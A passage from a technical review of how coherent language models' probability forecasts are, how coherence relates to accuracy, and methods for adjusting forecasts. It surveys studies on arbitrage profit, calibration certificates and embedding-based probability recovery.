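Relevant information sometimes made the model more coherent and sometimes less. Telling it how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself, start from the resulting proportions and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent. The model may have counted or adjusted differently in each session, though Andrews and Sarkar didn't test this. Naming the company made its answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline reduced coherence much more.

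Averaging five answers to each question before calculating the profit lowered the profit only modestly, because 95% of the model's answers were identical all five times. Chance variation between runs therefore can't explain most of this model's incoherence.

### One conversation or many

Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt reduced GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but less. Pairing events that overlapped or excluded each other, but weren't negations, made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone. So coherence seems to improve because the prompt includes the events that constrain an answer, rather than because it asks several questions at once.

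Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference on questions about current events. They tested the rules for complements, implication and reworded questions. For each rule they wrote ten sets of questions, using a public forecasting benchmark as their starting point. In separate chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
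|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

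The arbitrage profits on these pairs are 0.025, 0.115, 0.1 and 0.035. These pairs are examples of failures, so they can't be used to estimate the average. But when the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the question sets contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked one after another in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B-it, a smaller Google model. It also fell sharply for the third model, Qwen-2.5-32B, which came out in 2024 and doesn't reason before answering.

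These rates measure how often the answers were incoherent but not by how much. Filbry and colleagues deliberately counted every violation equally, reasoning that a bettor can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. So answers of 50% and 51% for an event and its negation would count as much as 35% and 88%. The implication test is especially strict because each set has six thresholds and fails if even one answer is out of order.

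A few of the supposed violations may also be coherent. In one set, the questions are whether Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on January 1. He could resign, so the two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. Another set treats courts "blocking" restrictions on mail-in ballots as the same event as courts "striking down" the restrictions. Qwen gave 70% to the first and 60% to the second, which is coherent if a court might block a rule temporarily and later uphold it. Problems like these could explain a few of the failures in separate chats, but not the large difference between separate chats and a single chat, since the questions were the same.

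A good coherence score means less when a model answers related questions in a single chat, because it can make later answers fit earlier ones. After giving a Democrat a 50% chance of winning, for example, it can subtract to get the chance that someone else wins, without knowing anything about the election. The human studies had a similar problem, because students who saw related questions together could make their answers add up. Asking the questions together is still sensible for someone who plans to use the answers together, but it doesn't show what the model would tell two users who each asked one of the questions.

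### How unreliable confidence can look coherent

A model's incoherence score can also be low merely because of the method used to obtain its confidence. Matta and colleagues compared three of the methods from the first section: stated confidence, the probability of "True" when the model checked its own answer, and agreement among 16 sampled answers. They mainly tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

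Their first test used 1,500 short factual questions. If the 16 samples contain several different answers, the model's confidence in those answers should add up to 1. The other two tests used questions with two steps, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this composer was born?" The product rule requires confidence in the final answer to equal confidence in the city multiplied by confidence in the mayor given the city. The implication rule requires confidence in the final answer to be no higher than confidence in the answer when the model is asked directly for the mayor of the right city, because the direct question leaves out a step that could go wrong.

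| Measure (lower is better) | Stated confidence | Probability of "True" | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the total and 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average gap in the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |

The model stated a probability near 1 for almost everything, which makes stated confidence look far better than sampling on the product rule, because 1 equals 1 times 1. An estimator that always gave probabilities near 0 would pass too. The implication rule has the same weakness, since two probabilities near 1 can violate it only slightly. Confidence concentrated near 0 and 1 broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, while confidence from sampling broke it on 31.0%.

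The first test shows that the stated probabilities were too high. If a model gives six different answers to a question and is nearly certain of each, its probabilities add up to about 6 instead of 1. The calibration errors confirm that most of this certainty was unjustified. Sampling passes the first test automatically, because the shares of 16 answers always add up to 1. So each of these perfect or near-perfect results came from how the numbers were produced, and is weak evidence of what the model knew.

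Matta and colleagues treat the 31% as evidence of real incoherence in the model, but the second question in their test contains information that the first doesn't. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that the composer was born in Paris and a 90% probability that a particular person is the mayor of Paris. It should then give at least an 81% probability that this person is the mayor of the composer's birthplace. If the second question states that the city is Lyon, and the model gives its answer for Lyon's mayor only a 40% probability, its confidence should fall to 40%. The test counts this drop as a violation, although the model was only wrong about the composer's birthplace. The product rule test has the same problem. Some of the 31% may also be chance, because a difference of one answer out of 16 is enough to reverse the order.

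On smaller samples, five other models broke the implication rule on 14% to 40% of questions. The standard errors were 7 to 9 percentage points, so most of the differences between these models could be due to chance. A model's training and instructions may also affect its coherence. A version of Llama with extra training on human ratings had a 15% larger gap in the product rule than the original. Telling a small Llama model to think step by step reduced its gap from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed how much its confidence depended on the wording of a question.

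### What moves the score most

In absolute terms, the choice of model had the largest effect in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. The best and worst models' scores differed by almost 0.2 on the same questions with the same prompt. The most harmful remarks raised GPT-OSS-120B's score to roughly 0.02, and questions that linked two stocks added only about 0.002.

In relative terms, the way probabilities were elicited mattered at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same 14 events rose from close to the 0.00005 that rounding allows when it saw them together to roughly 0.02 with a misleading remark. That could be a several-hundredfold difference, compared with about a hundredfold between models. Changing how Matta and colleagues measured confidence moved one model's violation rate on the implication rule by 26 percentage points, about as much as the range among the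 five other models.

The comparison in absolute terms could also understate the effect of elicitation. Andrews and Sarkar tried different prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because early tests suggested that it was unusually coherent, so its score had very little room to fall. If Mistral Small also became coherent when it saw all 14 questions together, the prompt would matter as much as the model. This is plausible, since all three models that Filbry and colleagues tested improved sharply within a single chat. It is also not known whether the 15 models would keep the same order with a different prompt.

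## Whether less coherent answers are less accurate

The true probabilities of a set of events are always coherent, so a forecaster's judgments are at least as far from the true probabilities as they are from the nearest coherent judgments. In the contest for the seat, the Euclidean distance from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the nearest coherent judgments is 0.115, so their distance from the true probabilities is at least 0.115. The arbitrage profit is a similar minimum for the largest single error. It is 0.067 here, so at least one of the three judgments is wrong by 0.067 or more.

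The distance from the truth could be much larger. It is 0.115 if the true probabilities are 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, but 0.949 if C is certain to win. Being close to coherence is therefore not in itself a sign of being close to the truth.

We need experiments to find out whether less coherent answers tend to be less accurate, and there are two separate claims to test. The first is that more coherent models are more accurate, which would help someone choose a model for forecasts about 2028. The second is that a model's less coherent answers are its less accurate ones, which would help someone decide which answers to check.

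Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a model answers 0.5 whenever it knows nothing about an event, and otherwise makes rough guesses for the event and its negation that don't quite add up to 1. Its most coherent answers are then its least informed ones, even if the model is more coherent and more accurate than every other model.

### Are more coherent models more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested the first claim on eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used two versions of GPT-4o and ran most models with and without an instruction to reason first, for a total of 15 forecasters.

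The forecasters answered 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. The outcomes became known between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. A language model also wrote related questions for each of the ten coherence rules, and the forecasters answered every question separately. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average incoherence, measured by the logarithmic market, with its Brier score. They left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger than it was.

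A positive correlation in this table means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the rule.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions | Does 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two conditional probabilities in a chain | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
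| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| "A or B" plus "A and B" equals A plus B | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

On the news questions, the three rules that a forecaster would violate by always answering 0.5 have the three highest correlations. This may explain why the negation rule did so badly, since a forecaster can satisfy it by answering 0.5 when unsure, but can't satisfy the conditional rule that way. The pattern is weaker on the forecasting-site questions, where one of the three rules has a correlation of only 0.20.

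These correlations are imprecise. With 14 unrelated forecasters, the 95% confidence interval for the combined correlation of 0.62 would run from about 0.13 to 0.87, but many of the forecasters were the same model with different instructions. The result also depends on how one measures incoherence. The combined correlations rise to 0.85 and 0.66 with Paleka and colleagues' second score, which compares a violation with sampling error.

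General ability is a confounder, because a better model may be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only a little lower than those for the combined coherence score. So coherence may have predicted accuracy mostly because it tracked general ability.

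Among more recent models, too, the less coherent ones tend to be less accurate. Across the 15 that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score (where higher is worse) was 0.91. The reason for this pattern may not matter to someone choosing a model, as long as coherence predicts accuracy, but it matters to anyone who hopes to make a model more accurate by making it more coherent.

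### Making a forecaster more coherent

Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system they call ArbitrageForecaster. To adjust a forecast with the negation rule, for example, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes the negation of the question.
2. The base model, GPT-4o-mini, forecasts both versions separately.
3. The system calculates the trader's best prices for the two forecasts in the logarithmic market.
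4. It reports the new price for the original question and discards the other one.

The result isn't automatically coherent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. Adjusting the first forecast with the second gives about 0.55, and adjusting the second with the third gives about 0.65, so the first two forecasts still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the adjustment up to four times. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds, with lower numbers better in every column:

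| Rule used to adjust | Negation | Rewording | Conditional | All ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

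Adjusting the forecasts with the negation rule made them nine times more coherent on negations but twice as incoherent on conditional probabilities. It also made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy is consistent with the guarantee about total error, because the Brier score here counts only the original question.

GPT-4o-mini was probably less accurate on the negated questions, and the adjustment carried some of that error into its forecasts. One round of adjustment raised the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204. If the system simply averaged each forecast with the one implied by the negated question, a rise that large would require a Brier score of at least 0.223 on the negated questions. The system actually averages log-odds, so 0.223 is only a rough guide.

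Two of the adjustments lowered the Brier score by about 0.01, perhaps only because they combined several forecasts of the same event. Paleka and colleagues conclude that none of the adjustments reliably improved accuracy.

The score on all ten rules still follows the Brier score quite closely in this table, while the two versions with the best negation scores have the worst Brier scores. The table covers only five versions of one small model, but it suggests that a coherence score is a better guide to accuracy when it includes rules that nobody has optimized for. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could similarly learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

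### Are a model's less coherent answers less accurate?

Differences in general ability can't explain a pattern within a single model's answers. Potash looked for such a pattern in seven models in October 2026, using problems with exact correct answers. In one problem, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time, and the model has to use each source's past reports to judge whether that source is careful or careless.

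In separate sessions, Potash asked for the probability that the plant would close, the probabilities that one of the sources, a newspaper, was careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The last four answers imply a second estimate of the first one. With the correct probabilities, the two agree:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

This calculation uses the rule of total probability, where 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful and 0.114 is the probability of closure if it is careful. The newspaper's reliability is a hidden variable because the model has to infer it.

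Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the rebuilt one in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a model said 0.40 directly but its other answers implied 0.307, the gap would be 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Any gap violates the rule, but its size isn't the distance to the nearest coherent answers.

The other problems involved faults in a pump or chains of claims about invented people and companies. Some problems stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually". Another set, about cause and effect, gave the models a table of counts.

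### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

A gap can appear because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, or because its judgments conflict whatever the wording. To separate these two causes, Potash posed some of the problems in three wordings, including "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". This gave three versions of each of 83 gaps.

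Let rᵢₖ be the gap for problem i in wording k. The calculation assumes that rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ, where μᵢ is the part that stays the same across wordings and eᵢₖ is noise with variance σ².

1. For each problem, calculate the variance of the three gaps. The average of these variances estimates σ², and σ is the rewording noise.
2. Average the three gaps for each problem. This average still contains some noise, with variance σ²/3, so its expected square is μᵢ² + σ²/3.
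3. Square these averages, take their mean over all the problems, and subtract σ²/3. The square root of the result is the persistent incoherence. If the result is negative, count it as zero.

Suppose the gaps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for one problem, and 0.3, 0 and −0.3 for another. The variances are 0.04 and 0.09, so σ² is their average, 0.065, and the rewording noise is its square root, 0.25. The average gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the mean of their squares is 0.045. Subtracting a third of σ² leaves 0.023, and the square root of that, 0.15, is the persistent incoherence. Without the subtraction it would have been 0.21.

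This table shows the main results. Everything except the correlation is in log-odds. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval for persistent incoherence excludes zero.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Average error of direct answer | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
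| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap. GLM's seems to come mostly from rewording noise, which averaging would reduce, while more of Gemini's seems to persist. This difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals for their persistent incoherence overlap a lot (0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini and 0 to 0.25 for GLM). DeepSeek was almost perfectly coherent on most problems and consistently wrong on a few.

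In the table, models with smaller average gaps tended to have smaller errors. The rank correlation was about 0.79, though seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

Longer reasoning didn't seem to make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same problem within each model. Answers to the wordings that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

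### How much of the correlation is mechanical

In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Gemini's direct answers were off by 0.41 on average when the gap was at most 0.1, and by 1.68 when it was above 0.5. For an event with a true probability of 50%, errors of these sizes are like answering 60% and 84%.

Some of the link between incoherence and inaccuracy is arithmetic. The gap between the direct and rebuilt answers can't be larger than the sum of their errors, so when the gap is large, at least one of the answers must be far from the truth. If the two answers had independent errors that followed the same bell curve on every problem, the size of the gap and the size of the direct answer's error would still have a rank correlation of about 0.37, even though no problem was harder than any other.

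But the direct and rebuilt answers usually share much of their error, which cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 on average and its rebuilt answers by 0.33, while the average gap between them was only 0.08. With that much shared error, arithmetic alone would produce a correlation close to zero, but the actual correlation was 0.62.

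The rest probably arises because some problems are harder than others. Across all seven models, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 when the problem stated every number and 0.69 when it used words. Gaps were generally larger with words too. Part of the correlation is therefore of little practical use, because anyone can see whether a problem contains numbers without asking a model related questions. The errors on the verbal problems also depend partly on how a model interprets the words. A model that takes "usually" to mean 80% can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong if the hidden number was 70%.

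A gap may also add no information beyond the model's own answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They asked it whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether the label did not apply. When Jev's first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.142 on average. When the first answer was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, the average difference was 0.018. A user would already treat an answer near 0.5 as uncertain. But the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, were about as incoherent when it was confident as when it wasn't, so the check adds information for that model.

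### Which of the two answers is wrong

A large gap shows that something is wrong but not which answer to trust. Potash found that the more accurate answer varied by model. When Gemini's gap was above 0.5, its rebuilt answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. The rebuilt answer was closer 28% of the time for Claude Haiku and 38% for DeepSeek, whose largest errors were in the probabilities it gave to the hidden variable. For Grok and GLM, each answer was closer about half the time. GPT and Claude Opus had too few large gaps to tell.

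Across all the problems, not just those with a large gap, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Always using the rebuilt answer would therefore have made most answers worse.

One of DeepSeek's mistakes shows that a gap can sometimes reveal its cause. The problem gave counts of how many batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging, and asked for the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. But technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the production line where it worked better, so the correct answer was 0.605. DeepSeek's separate answers about each production line were all correct and together implied exactly 0.605.

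Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found an even sharper contrast between Jev and a smaller open system called Laya. Each had to sort 1,000 customer requests into 150 specific types, which belonged to ten broad categories. Joy asked for the type directly, and also rebuilt it by multiplying the probability of each category by the probability of each type within it. Both systems were very incoherent:

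| System | Accuracy of direct answers | Accuracy of rebuilt answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| Laya | 23.1% | 44.4% |

Trusting the rebuilt answers would have been a serious mistake with Jev and a large improvement with Laya.

Some of this incoherence may not be the systems' fault. When given a request for help paying an electricity bill, Jev was certain of the correct type, "pay bill", but chose "utility" as the broad category. These answers conflict only because the dataset puts bill payments under "banking", and the question about categories didn't explain this.

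### What incoherence proves about calibration

Incoherence can sometimes prove that a model is miscalibrated even when the correct answers are unknown. Li and colleagues asked Jev how likely each of three labels was for 160 texts, each of which had exactly one correct label. Jev's three probabilities for a text added up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1. Whichever labels are correct, a third of the statements that a particular label applies are true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.380, which is 0.047 too high.

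This works because a calibrated forecaster's average probability for each event equals the event's frequency, and frequencies are always coherent. If the average answers are incoherent, at least some of the answers must be miscalibrated. But individual answers can be incoherent without being miscalibrated. In Kato's earlier example, where the answer for the negation is always 0.5, the answers to both questions are perfectly calibrated even though every pair of answers is incoherent.

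Kato adds two more pairs of answers to show exactly how much can be proved. Each row of the table occurs a quarter of the time:

| Answer for the event | Answer for its negation | Distance from coherence | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The distance is the average change per answer. The average answers, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent, so they prove nothing. To find out what the individual answers prove, Kato imagines a bettor who stakes up to half a bet on each question, knowing only the answer given to that question.

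In the third row, the bettor buys half a bet on the event for nothing and half a bet on its negation for 0.375. One of them pays 0.5, so the profit is 0.125 whatever happens. In the fourth row, selling half a bet on each earns the same. The bettor would like to buy the negation in the first row and sell it in the second. But its price is 0.5 in both rows, so the bettor has to treat them alike and can't guarantee a profit from either.

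The average guaranteed profit is 0.0625. Kato proves that the highest average profit such a bettor can guarantee equals the smallest calibration error possible given the answers. The predictor's calibration error, averaged over the two questions, must therefore be at least 0.0625. It would be exactly 0.0625 if the event happened whenever the first answer was 1 and never when it was 0.

The average distance from coherence is 0.1875, which is three times the lower bound on ordinary calibration error that can be proved from the answers. This distance is a lower bound on a stricter kind of calibration error, which compares the probabilities with how often the events happen after each combination of answers.

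These bounds also can't show which question the model is miscalibrated on. If a model's answers to a question and its negation add up to 1.19 on average, it is miscalibrated on at least one of the two, but its answers are always consistent with perfect calibration on either one alone.

### Seven certificates from real models

Kato used this method to calculate certificates, which are lower limits on calibration error that allow for chance. Kato tested Jev and three models that anyone can run: Eikos-4B, Qwen3.5-4B and a version of DeBERTa, an older language model. The models classified news articles into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. For each text, they answered 12 or 47 related questions, such as whether it was about sport and whether it was not about sport.

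Small changes in the answers can greatly change the exact bound. In one of Kato's examples, rounding the answers to two decimal places reduces the bound from above 0.25 to zero. The certificates therefore use bets that change only gradually as the answer changes, which makes the bound lower but more stable. The program learned how to bet from earlier texts and always set its bets before it received the answers to the next one.

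Kato registered the analysis in advance. All seven certificates were positive, from 0.029 for Jev on the news articles to 0.194 for Qwen3.5 on the encyclopedia entries. Jev has no certificate for the encyclopedia entries because it did not meet the criterion for the full test after a pilot of 200 texts. If the texts are independent draws from the same source, the chance that any of the seven certificates is too high is at most 5%.

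The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration errors estimated from the correct labels. A simpler version, which places the same bets whatever the answers are, did about as well, so most of what the certificates detected was probably a bias in the average answers, like the one in Jev's 0.380.

A certificate also sets a lower limit on how much of the Brier score comes from miscalibration, because the average squared error is at least the square of the average error. This limit is 0.038 for Qwen3.5 on the encyclopedia entries, but only 0.0008 for Jev on the news articles.

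## Whether coherence adjustment makes model forecasts more accurate

Moving a language model's forecasts to the nearest coherent set can make them slightly more accurate. In a test on 1,587 forecasting questions, Yuan and colleagues found that this adjustment lowered the Brier score by 2.8%, while averaging ten forecasts of the same question lowered it by 6.6%. A model they trained to reconcile related forecasts lowered it by 9.3%, mostly because it was given the reasoning behind the forecasts.

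### A test on 1,587 questions

The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that regularly adds yes-or-no questions about future events. Yuan and colleagues used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on datasets such as economic statistics and share prices, all released between May and July 2026. They gave the two groups equal weight in every result. The forecasts came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, which could search for news published before each question's release.

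Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each original question. These covered the complement of the original event, a chain of nested events, and, for about a quarter of the originals, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. A language model checked that the relations held, and Yuan and colleagues reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no mistakes. Each original and its related questions formed a cluster, which averaged about seven questions, and GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately.

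The forecasts were very incoherent. The summed probabilities of an event and its complement differed from 1 by a root-mean-square of 0.22, and those of the sets of alternatives differed from 1 by 0.47.

The table compares several ways of correcting the forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.152 before correction. Negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" covers complements and alternatives, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

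| Method | Brier score | Incoherence in sums | Incoherence in nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Moving forecasts towards their cluster's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Moving forecasts towards 0 or 1 | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciling the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

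The trained model was significantly more accurate than the nearest coherent forecasts, but its lead over the average of ten runs could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Averaging works by reducing the random variation between runs. If all ten runs are equally accurate on average, an improvement of this size implies that GPT-5.1's answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Coherence adjustment needs about seven forecasts for each original question, nearly as many as the ten used for averaging. Repeating the same question was therefore a better use of computation on these questions than asking related ones.

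The last row shows that perfectly coherent forecasts can be less accurate than incoherent ones. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions, the forecasts and a list of the rules, and told it to satisfy every rule. It did, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the nearest coherent forecasts, and GPT-5.1 could produce others.

### How adjustment can spoil a correct forecast

Yuan and colleagues warn that adjustment can do harm, and give an example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.45 for both. Whether this helps depends on the true probabilities:

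| True probabilities | Squared errors before | Squared errors after | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.0100 and 0.0100 | 0.0025 and 0.0025 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0 and 0.0400 | 0.0025 and 0.0225 | 0.015 |

In the second row, the forecast for a 1% win was exactly right, and the adjustment made it less accurate. The total error still fell by the same amount as in the first row. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee improvement on any single question.

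Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier score from only the original questions, about one in seven of those adjusted, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the score would improve. The 2.8% improvement is an empirical result.

The complements show where the guaranteed improvement can go. Their outcomes follow from those of the originals, so Yuan and colleagues could score them too. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the complements, with a Brier score of 0.1765 against 0.1517 for the originals. Suppose we adjust each original using only its complement. If p is the original forecast, r is 1 minus the forecast for the complement, and y is the outcome, the adjusted forecast is the average of p and r, and its squared error is

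((p + r)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(r − y)² − ¼(p − r)²

The mean of (p − r)² was 0.0468, so the adjusted forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.0758 + 0.0882 − 0.0117, or about 0.1524. Forecasts for the complements, which a model wrote as checks, would become much more accurate, but forecasts for the original questions would get very slightly worse. Something similar probably happened when Paleka and colleagues used negated questions to adjust ArbitrageForecaster and its Brier score rose.

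Adjusting whole clusters lowered the score for the originals to 0.1474, so the nested events and alternatives must have added useful information that the complements lacked.

### What the reasoning added

A reader can't tell from the numbers 0.40 and 0.50 which of the two forecasts is wrong, but might be able to tell from the reasoning behind them. For example, if one forecast is based on an analysis of the candidate's party and the other on recent polls, the reader can judge which argument is stronger or combine them.

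Yuan and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to adjust forecasts. It reads all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in a cluster and answers "yes" or "no" to one of the questions. Its probability of "yes" becomes the new forecast. They trained it on earlier ForecastBench questions, giving about equal weight to three penalties: the Brier score on the original questions, the incoherence of the cluster, and the squared distance from the old forecasts.

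They then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Brier score | Incoherence in sums |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of a cluster | −8.9% | −58% |
| No reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 with the reasoning, but no extra training | −5.8% | −18% |

Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy. Removing the penalty for incoherence did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.70), and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same one (p = 0.78). The model could therefore get nearly all of its extra accuracy without related questions or a penalty for incoherence.

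Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are necessary to improve both coherence and accuracy as much as they did. This conclusion is fair for the two goals together, but only the reasoning clearly mattered for accuracy. The penalty made the forecasts more coherent without measurably reducing their accuracy, which is useful to someone who has to base several decisions on them.

The version without reasoning is also a good test of how much forecasts can be improved using the numbers alone. Although it had learned from past outcomes, which least squares can't do, it improved the Brier score by about as much as moving to the nearest coherent forecasts did.

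### Imposing the rules on a model's internal numbers

A model might represent more coherent probabilities internally than it states. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried to recover them from Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as how likely eight rolls of a ten-sided die are to add up to more than 15, and the complement of each. For every question they recorded the embedding, here the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes for the final token.

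They trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, in two alternating steps:

1. The network compresses an embedding into ten numbers and tries to rebuild the original embedding from them.
2. The network flips the sign of the first number, leaves the other nine alone, and tries to build the embedding of the complementary question.

The second step works only if the first number captures whatever changes when an event is replaced by its complement. Log-odds change sign, so an event with a probability of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39 and its complement has −1.39. Zhu and colleagues therefore rescaled the first number, treated it as log-odds, and converted it into a probability. The network was not given the true probabilities or Gemma's stated probabilities.

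They tested the method on 480 new questions and their complements. In this table, incoherence is the average gap between 1 and the sum for an event and its complement, and the error is the mean squared difference from the true probability:

| Estimate | Incoherence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by Gemma | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |
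| Recovered without the second step | 0.346 | 0.114 |
| Probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Their error on new questions was slightly higher, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). On the questions used for training, their error was slightly lower (0.059 against 0.060). The results on new questions don't support the paper's suggestion that such probabilities could be more accurate than stated ones.

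The probe fit the training questions almost perfectly but failed completely on new ones, while the autoencoder, which was trained without correct answers, did about as well as Gemma itself. A coherence rule can therefore help find information about probability in a model's activations, even if it doesn't improve on the model's own answers.

Ordinary coherence adjustment would probably have beaten every method in the table. For an event and its complement, least squares lowers the average squared error by a quarter of the squared gap between the sum of their probabilities and 1. The mean squared gap is at least the square of the mean gap, or 0.137², so the error would have fallen from 0.093 to 0.088 or less. Dividing each probability by their sum does not always lower the error. If a model gives an event 0 and its complement 0.3, division changes these to 0 and 1, while least squares changes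 them to 0.35 and 0.65.

### Coherence as a training target

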